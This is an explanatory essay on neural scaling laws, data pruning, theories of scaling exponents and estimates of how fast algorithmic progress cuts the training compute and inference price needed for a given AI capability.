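If ten times as much data improves a model only slightly, most of the added examples must add little to what it has already learned. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether leaving out redundant examples could change the shape of the scaling curve. The paper began with a perceptron, a very simple network that learns a boundary between two classes of points. Points near the boundary are harder to classify than distant ones and give much more information about its exact position.

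A perceptron's error is inversely proportional to the number of random examples it is trained on. If it always keeps only the hardest half of the examples, the error falls quickly at first but eventually returns to the same power law. If it instead keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

This works only if the learner can tell which examples are hard. In the theory, the learner ranks examples with a rough first guess at the boundary. If that guess is off by 10 degrees, discarding more than about 76% of a very large pool brings no further benefit, and the power law returns. If it is off by 20 degrees, the limit is 54%. The pool must also grow much faster than the set used for training, so the method saves training compute but still requires collecting and ranking a great deal of data.

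Sorscher and colleagues then trained image classifiers on three standard collections of pictures, and the classifiers' error did fall faster than a power law over the range tested. On ImageNet, the largest of the three, the researchers could discard only about 20% of the pictures without losing accuracy, partly because people had already selected the collection's pictures carefully.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example separately generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, the range where the largest gains should appear. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) offers a theory of when selection helps and uses it to explain LIMO and s1, two projects that taught models to reason with about 1,000 carefully chosen examples each. But both projects started with models already trained on trillions of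 tokens of ordinary text.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough compute, pretraining can work best on unfiltered data. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher whom MacKenzie interviewed, has seen the opposite with Maltese. Much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation, and a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on a careful selection. Both findings can hold if most of the text a filter would remove is merely uninformative in the first case but misleading in the second. Research on data selection shows that the power law depends on how people choose the examples, but the evidence for an exponential curve comes from theory and image classifiers, not from the pretraining of large language models.

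### Where power laws might come from

A power law in the loss could reflect a power law in the data. In natural data, a few patterns, such as common words and basic grammar, account for much of what a model can predict, and many rarer patterns account for the rest. Statisticians can measure this by splitting the variation in a dataset into independent directions and ranking them by how much variation each contains. In natural images and text, these amounts fall off roughly as a power law.

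Simple linear networks provably learn the largest directions in the data first. If large language models behave similarly, more parameters or longer training would let them learn progressively smaller directions, and the loss would follow a power law because the sizes of the directions do. A better architecture might learn the directions faster, but it would not change them. This would explain why very different networks have similar scaling curves when trained on the same kind of data.

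Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, shows what this argument leaves out. Suppose the pattern ranked j reduces the loss by an amount proportional to j^(−b), with b greater than 1. After a model has learned the first k patterns, the rest add up to a loss of about k^(−(b−1)). If k grows as C^ρ with compute, then

**reducible loss ∝ C^(−ρ(b − 1))**

The exponent is therefore (b − 1)ρ, where b depends on the data and ρ on the learner. For example, if b is 1.6, a learner with ρ = 1 has an exponent of 0.6, and one with ρ = 0.25 has an exponent of 0.15. A learner that skips some patterns and picks up later ones can have a larger exponent than the formula gives, up to 0.40 in the second case. Two architectures share an exponent only if they also get through the list at comparable rates. The chemistry results fit this account, since a network that already handles rotation does not have to relearn the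 same pattern for every orientation.

Theories differ about what the patterns are. One treats them as separate skills that a model learns in order of how often it needs them. Word frequencies offer an analogy. The second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on (Zipf's law). *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from these frequencies and deduces how vocabulary grows in longer texts, then how predictable long texts are, and finally the scaling law. Each step requires its own assumptions, and why language has these statistics remains unexplained.

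Another theory, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, treats a model as dividing the space of possible inputs into small regions and fitting a simple function in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, where d is the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. The theory gives an exponent of about 4/d for model size, so loss falls more slowly as models grow when the data have more dimensions. This is hard to test on language because estimates of the exponent differ. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies 11 or 12, probably mainly because Kaplan's formula had no term for irreducible loss. The theory also has trouble explaining the results for molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh observe that molecules have about three dimensions per atom and that rotation accounts for only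 three in total, too few to explain such different exponents.

A third explanation, which does not require a power law in the data, is that a model's representations interfere with each other less as the model gets wider. A language model represents each word or concept as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Models have to fit more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, into a few thousand dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere slightly with each other. Researchers call this overlap superposition. If the representations are spread out as evenly as possible, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width should halve the error from interference.

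Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a small artificial network with adjustable superposition. When superposition was weak, the network represented only the most common features, and the exponent depended on how often each feature appeared. When it was strong, the network's error was inversely proportional to its width for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not for extremely uneven ones. In four families of open-weight models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. The Chinchilla models gave 0.88. Both are close to the predicted value of 1, but the theory covers only the error due to limited width, and the artificial network lacks the layers that process language in a real model.

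### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues went further in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) and predicted the exponent for a particular body of text from measurements of that text. They studied how the loss depends on the number of training tokens, P, when data is the only constraint.

They first measured how much context helps. The next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text, but each additional token helps less. If H_n is the average uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens, then approximately

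**H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)**

H_∞ is the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited context. The larger the entropy exponent γ, the faster uncertainty falls as the context grows.

The next step was to work out how much context a model can learn to use. Tokens in the same passage are correlated. A story that mentions a dog, for example, is more likely than usual to mention a bone 20 words later. The strength of these correlations falls with distance roughly as n^(−β), where β is the correlation exponent. A model has to detect them in a limited sample of text, and the random noise in such a sample shrinks only as 1/√P. It can therefore detect a correlation at distance n only when n^(−β) is larger than about P^(−1/2). The longest useful context, n*, then grows as

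**n\* ∝ P^(1/(2β))**

Putting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives the scaling law:

**L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−α), where α = γ/(2β)**

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
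| Predicted scaling exponent, α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fall in reducible loss from ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

On TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes 2^(2 × 0.88), or about 3.4, times as much text, and lowers the reducible loss by 20%.

The researchers then trained models in the style of GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of text. The loss fell at close to the predicted rates on both datasets. They also plotted a separate learning curve for each context length. These curves looked very different, but nearly coincided when rescaled with the measured values of γ and β. This is a more demanding test than matching one slope, because a wrong mechanism would be unlikely to line up so many curves.

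The prediction depends partly on neural networks, because there are too many possible contexts to count and the researchers instead estimated the uncertainty of the text from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, including Mamba, which is not a Transformer (the architecture of most language models). This suggests that γ is a property of the text. But the correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the researchers had to choose which to use. The predictions for the two datasets also differ by only about 1.6 times their combined error, so they are weak evidence that different texts have different exponents.

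These experiments were also much smaller in scale than commercial training. The models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current models accept over 100,000 and learn from trillions of tokens. The theory covers only training limited by data, so it does not give the exponent for compute.

The formula's main assumption is that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, so that the main obstacle is always the text further back. Whether this holds depends on the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed it for contexts of up to 12 tokens in one of their GPT-2-style models. They expect it to fail for shallow networks, which would learn more slowly than the formula predicts. But convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learned an artificial language with a simple hierarchical structure faster than Transformers did. The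 researchers therefore leave open the possibility that an undiscovered architecture would have a larger exponent for real language.

### Does the exponent depend on the text at all?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the details of the data mostly affect the constants in a scaling law, while general features of language models fix the exponents. Besides the effect of width, they propose two mechanisms. First, successive layers make partly independent errors that average out, so the error from limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers. Second, the softmax function, which converts a model's outputs into probabilities, slows learning as the model becomes more confident in its predictions. The loss due to incomplete training is then inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, or of the amount of data if the model sees each token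 once.

An exponent for compute follows from these rules. Doubling both the width and the depth gives a model about eight times as many parameters and halves its error, so the error falls as N^(−1/3). Data has the same exponent, so the best strategy is to increase parameters and data equally, each as C^(1/2). The reducible loss then falls as

**C^(−1/6)**

The theory predicts that ten times as much compute would remove 32% of the reducible loss. Hoffmann's original constants give 30%, and the corrected ones give 34%. The theory also predicts Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data.

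This is a good match for a theory whose exponents were not fitted to the data, but the test has weaknesses. Liu and Gore excluded undertrained models because they expect the formula to hold only later in training. Their evidence for the effects of width and depth comes from a limited range of model shapes. They also present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

Liu and Gore's prediction conflicts with Cagnetta's. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for data is 0.366, close to a third but about 2 to 2.6 times as large as the values Cagnetta and colleagues predicted for their two datasets. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's theory describes early training, when a model's predictions are still uncertain, and that theirs applies later. Researchers could test this by training the same large model well beyond the early stage on texts with very different statistics, and checking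 whether the exponents differ between texts, as Cagnetta's theory predicts, or the constants do, as Liu and Gore's predicts.

There is some evidence on both sides. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* cites work in which changing the training data changed the scaling exponent of an otherwise identical model. But Barkeshli and colleagues observed power laws in networks trained on random walks, which have no obvious power law of their own. The power-law shape may therefore have several causes, even if the data determine the exponent in some cases.

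### Chess, weather and oil wells

Diminishing returns to computation also occur outside neural networks. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records from five fields and found that steady improvement in all of them took exponentially more computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained by computing power | Data points |
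|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error about 0.3°F smaller | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing a time trend | 33 |

In some of these fields, the reason for the pattern is clear. If a chess program considers ten possible moves at each turn, it must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. A weather model that doubles its resolution in all three dimensions needs at least eight times as much computation. Neither reason depends on the statistics of text. The common pattern is therefore better evidence that hard problems often have diminishing returns than that a single law governs them all.

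The pattern also depends on how people measure success. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in a player's odds against a given opponent. A gain of 242 points multiplies those odds by about four. Measured in odds, chess performance grows as computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.6.

Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power caused the improvements, because forecasters and engineers tested larger calculations before paying for bigger machines. But algorithms improved over the same years, so the estimated effect of computing power may include some of the effect of better methods. The protein estimate is based on only five data points. The oil estimate is fragile too. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would add nearly 230 points to a success rate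 that can't exceed 100%. The figures make sense only if drilling also became much harder every year, as the study estimates.

New methods can also change such a relationship. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned to forecast from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, and it beat the leading conventional system on most measures. But it was trained on decades of observations that conventional weather models had processed on large computers.

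### Would a different law favour small machines?

If the exponent depends only on the data, a better architecture improves only the constant. Under the formula based on Hoffmann's original constants, an architecture that makes compute ten times as effective lowers the reducible loss by 30% for every developer. A developer with 1,000 times as much compute as its rival still has about a third of the rival's reducible loss.

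New data or a new objective could change a scaling law's exponent. Reinforcement learning is the most important current example. Its objective is not to predict text, so theories based on the statistics of text do not apply to it directly. Children learn to speak from far less language than any large model is trained on, so the present curves are unlikely to be a limit on learning in general.

But a larger exponent would not necessarily help small machines catch up. If the exponent for compute doubled from 0.155 to 0.31, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute as its rival would have about an eighth of the rival's reducible loss instead of about a third. Its relative advantage would grow, although the absolute difference might become too small to matter. Small machines would benefit more if extra compute stopped helping, or if a method that did not improve with scale beat those that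 did. These outcomes are possible because scaling laws are fitted curves, but that does not make them likely.

Even a permanent law of diminishing returns would not mean that today's capabilities will always need data centres. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, three years before he lost to Deep Blue. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computation needed to play at that level.

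## How fast does the computation needed for a given capability fall?

Developers need several times less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. Estimates of the yearly factor run from about 2 to 60, largely because they hold different things fixed. Some track accuracy on one old test. Others track the error in predicting text, a score across dozens of tests, or the price of answering a set of questions. The factor also depends on whether a developer is the first to reach a level of ability or is catching up with a rival.

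### Two early estimates

The most straightforward way to measure progress in methods is to fix a target and train successive designs until they reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012. They trained other researchers' designs from the following seven years and counted the operations each one used to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

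AlexNet's accuracy was low by 2019 standards. Pilz and colleagues discuss a higher target, 93% accuracy on ImageNet, for which the required computation halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall each year. Progress was also faster at harder targets in later data on language models.

For *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used published results because retraining every large language model would cost far too much. They collected over 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula for loss in which each parameter and training token counts for more the later a model appears, so a 2023 model is equivalent to a larger 2012 model trained on more text. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval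 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold fall each year (1.8 to 5.3). This is the source of the widely quoted "threefold" figure.

The effects of better methods and more compute are hard to separate in the fit, because newer models usually had both. The fit also measures progress only by loss, so it leaves out gains from training that makes a model more useful without improving its prediction of text.

### Joining many tests into one scale

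Measuring capability instead of loss requires a test that stays informative for years, and most do not. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while the best recent models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and tests on one scale, much as a chess rating can compare two players who have never met. The formula is

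**score = σ(α(C − D))**

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped curve that researchers also use to convert loss into test scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted all these values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. Because C and D affect the scores only through the difference between them, the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.5, they would score 29% and 54%. The harder test separates the two models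 much better, but their capabilities are the same on both tests.

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. To find out how much of this came from better methods, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

**C = k ln F + b**

Here F is training compute, k is the value of additional compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that Meta trained in the same way. Because b is constant within a generation, any difference in capability must come from compute. The average value of k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units.

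Once k is known, the formula gives b for any model with a known capability and training compute. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore give up 0.297 units' worth of compute each year and still reach the same capability. The compute needed falls each year by a factor of

**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

This approach avoids the main weakness of the 2024 estimate because it derives k from models that differ in compute but share the same methods. However, it uses only 12 models, and the three generations give different results.

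| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A small k gives a high rate, because if compute adds less to capability, methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Their overall range is 1 to 50, so they cannot rule out the earlier threefold figure. They also calculated a rate of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, for the models with the best methods of their day, whether or not these were the most capable.

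The central estimate fits the other evidence on compute. If better methods added 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year, compute added the other 0.25. At k = 0.168, that requires training compute to grow 4.5-fold a year, about as fast as developers were increasing it.

The sixfold figure may still overstate progress in methods. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise a model for particular tests without making it better in general. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was also a reasoning model, which uses extra compute to reason before answering. F counts only training compute, so some of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to inference.

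### Catching up with an existing level

An analyst can also measure falling compute requirements without estimating k, by choosing a test score, finding the first model to reach it, and then tracking the least training compute with which any model has done so. One such analysis covers models released between March 2023 and September 2025 and uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. Across score levels, the compute needed fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data is 57-fold, usually rounded to 60. The compute needed halves every three months at the median rate and every two months at the weighted average.

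The compute needed to reach a given score falls by between twofold and about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The fastest fall is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first in the data, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later using, by outside estimates, far less compute. That difference is too large to be explained by a week of improvement in AI methods.

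Such cases do not explain the whole result, although critics argued that they do. In the critics' view, xAI and Meta used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods when they trained Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so almost any later model of similar ability looks like a breakthrough. Without these two models, the weighted average is still 44-fold and the median is still 16-fold. But removing them lowers the average by almost a quarter, so the average is not very robust and the median is the safer figure.

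Several other problems probably make the rate look too high. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests or to have seen the questions, and they often reason for longer. The method also uses the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of the calculation gave a rate of 200-fold a year because the compute figures for a few models were wrong. Ho and colleagues tried the same approach in an appendix and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider it less reliable than their main method.

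A single pair of models is easier to check. Alibaba trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about a tenth as much compute and scored higher when it reasoned before answering. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to 40-fold a year. The two models were also about equally capable after pretraining alone, so reasoning does not explain the whole improvement. But Alibaba used larger models to help train the smaller one, and the compute figure for the smaller model excludes the compute used for those larger models.

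Matching a capability takes less computation than reaching it first, partly because a later developer can train its model to imitate a stronger one, which is called distillation. The later developer also knows that the goal is achievable and may know which methods worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) calls these advantages "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

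The catch-up rate is the relevant one for predicting how soon other developers will be able to afford today's capabilities. It is much less useful for predicting how fast the leaders' own methods improve, since they have nobody to copy. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. But developers often do not disclose whether a model is distilled.

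### The price of a test score

Users care more about what it costs to run a model than what it cost to train. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. For example, they had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They then fitted the equation

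**ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time**

where performance is the test score converted to log odds. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same.

The price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. Results for a software engineering test were similar but much less certain, because they were based on only 21 prices. These figures are for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, prices fell at little more than half that rate.

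Some earlier studies found that the price per token for a given performance fell by up to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get a lower figure partly because they count all the tokens a model uses. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. As with image recognition, progress was faster at higher levels of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

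They then separated the effects of competition, hardware and methods on the fall in price. Any company can run an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. The owner of a closed model can charge more, at least until competitors catch up. So if closed models fall in price faster than open ones, the difference roughly measures the effect of competition. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the improvement in hardware leaves the contribution of methods, about threefold a year.

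Suppose the price of closed models falls sixfold in a year and that of open models fourfold. Competition then accounts for the difference, a factor of 1.5. If chips provide a third more computation per dollar, methods account for the remaining factor of 3, since 1.5 × 1.33 × 3 ≈ 6. If chips instead provide 49% more, methods account for a factor of only 2.7.

The estimate for methods therefore includes any errors in the other two. It also includes everything else that makes a model cheaper to run, such as better training data, distillation and a design called mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the model. Companies that host open models may also have cut their profit margins during this period, which would make methods look more important than they were. Gundlach and colleagues support their figure with an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency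 after removing the effect of hardware. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it is only 1.8-fold a year.

The compute needed for inference can fall threefold a year while the compute needed for training falls sixfold. Under Hoffmann's rule, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while inference compute per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A method that makes a model 2.4 times smaller without reducing its ability therefore cuts training compute by a factor of about six, but inference compute per token by a factor of only 2.4. The relationship is loose in practice, because developers often train small models on extra text and have them generate more reasoning text.

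The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but the price of running the best models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and used more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in top scores was associated with higher spending on inference.

### New evidence from late 2026

These estimates all use data ending by November 2025, and outsiders had to guess how much compute went into many closed models. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He gave the same figure as McCandlish, less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most Claude models of 2026, and said public estimates were usually too high. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

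In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though he has lowered his earlier guess that one series of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If analysts overestimated the compute behind recent models, they attributed some gains to compute that came from methods, and their estimates of algorithmic progress are too low.

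Kaplan's disclosure allows a rough check on the sixfold figure. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, so a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used at most five times as much. At k = 0.168, that adds at most 0.27 units of capability. But some of these Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026, so they must be better than GPT-5, which is 1.05 units above GPT-4. Better methods therefore account for at least 0.78 units, equivalent to about 100 times as much compute. GPT-4 and these Claude models were released roughly three years apart, so the gain is nearly fivefold a year. The true rate is higher to the extent that the Claude models surpassed GPT-5 or used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the estimate is also uncertain because k is.

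Much of this progress would not show up in a study of loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates using Ho and colleagues' method.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

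OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either reasoning model but also a lower score. Anthropic's scores rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with almost no change in loss. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall again. An estimate based on loss would have missed most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

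Progress also seems to have sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi quotes this finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

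METR was confident that the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) also reports. Training compute may have kept growing and contributing to progress, but METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Karthik Tadepalli gives more credit to the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

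**progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

If AI tools double effective research labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase both together. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then be below 50%, compared with 80% in METR's report. In both accounts, progress sped up mainly because Anthropic found better methods faster, but in Tadepalli's it needed much more compute to find them.

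METR saw Anthropic's internal records of algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the public version of the report, which therefore gives no new yearly rate. Ho and colleagues' formula cannot supply one either. If total progress doubled from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year while compute still contributed 0.25, methods would contribute 0.85, equivalent to a 160-fold yearly fall in the compute needed. The more likely explanation for such a high figure is that a value of k based on Llama models does not apply to models that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

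### From $100 million to $1,000

The cost of training a model of fixed capability falls with both cheaper computation and better methods. If computation per dollar grows 49% a year, Somala's estimate for AI chips, and the compute needed falls sixfold, the cost falls by a factor of 1.49 × 6 ≈ 8.9 a year. Going from $100 million to $1,000 is a 100,000-fold reduction, which takes

**ln(100,000) ÷ ln(8.9) ≈ 5.3 years**

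If methods improve threefold each year, the yearly factor is about 4.5 and the same reduction takes nearly eight years. The other estimates give a wider range.

| Yearly gain from methods | Basis of the estimate | Years from $100 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 12.2 |
| 3-fold | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 7.7 |
| 6-fold | Combined scale of 38 tests | 5.3 |
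| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 3.6 |
| 57-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 2.6 |

Most of the reduction comes from better methods. In the sixfold case, hardware becomes about 8 times as cost-effective over the 5.3 years, while the compute needed falls about 12,000-fold. Even if computation per dollar did not improve, the reduction would take 6.4 years instead of 5.3. The rise in chip rents and memory prices in 2026 therefore matters less to this forecast than the uncertainty about methods.

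Somala's measure excludes the switch to shorter numbers, so multiplying the two rates does not count it twice. Like the cost identity, the calculation excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. It also excludes the cost of any stronger model that the developer copies. The last omission matters most for the two catch-up rates, which a developer may be unable to achieve without a stronger model to learn from.

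The forecast also assumes that both rates stay constant for years, and that methods work as well in small training runs as in large ones. At the rents and chip speeds used earlier to cost training runs, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After 5.3 years of sixfold gains, a model of the same ability would need only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixtieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By then, a single chip that rented for as much as an H100 does now could do the training in about 18 days. No estimate of the yearly rate shows that gains measured on much larger models would hold at that size.

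## Do efficiency gains themselves depend on large compute?

If some methods save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones, a company with a data centre benefits more than a hobbyist, and some of the apparent progress in methods comes from growth in compute. Finding better methods may also take large experiments. In either case, the efficiency gains that are supposed to make data centres unnecessary would depend partly on them.

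Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain and assumed it was the same at every scale, because they had too little data to check. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026) by training old and new kinds of language model at several sizes.

### A gain that varies with the budget

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method reaches a certain loss with C operations, the new method reaches the same loss with

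**C ÷ f(C)**

A method that always halves the computation has f(C) = 2 at every budget. But the gain changes with the budget if the two methods have different scaling exponents. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

**f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)**

If α and β are equal, the gain is constant. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing with the budget.

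### Many small improvements

The researchers first changed one component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the network's internal values before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
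| A newer way of encoding the order of tokens (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The gains did not multiply. Four changes that should together have given a gain of 3.55 gave only 1.33. Multiplying the separate gains for the whole step from the LSTM, an older type of network, to a modern Transformer predicts 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than a Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine. The test therefore exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed. The figures also depend on the procedure, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the 1.33 to 2.7 and the 7.9 to 5.9.

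Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture of experts raises the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 study of published results implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Small improvements measured on small models therefore explain very little of that gain.

### LSTMs against Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer can access any earlier token directly, and in training it processes all of a passage's tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017.

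| Model | Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times as much |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times as much |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times as much |

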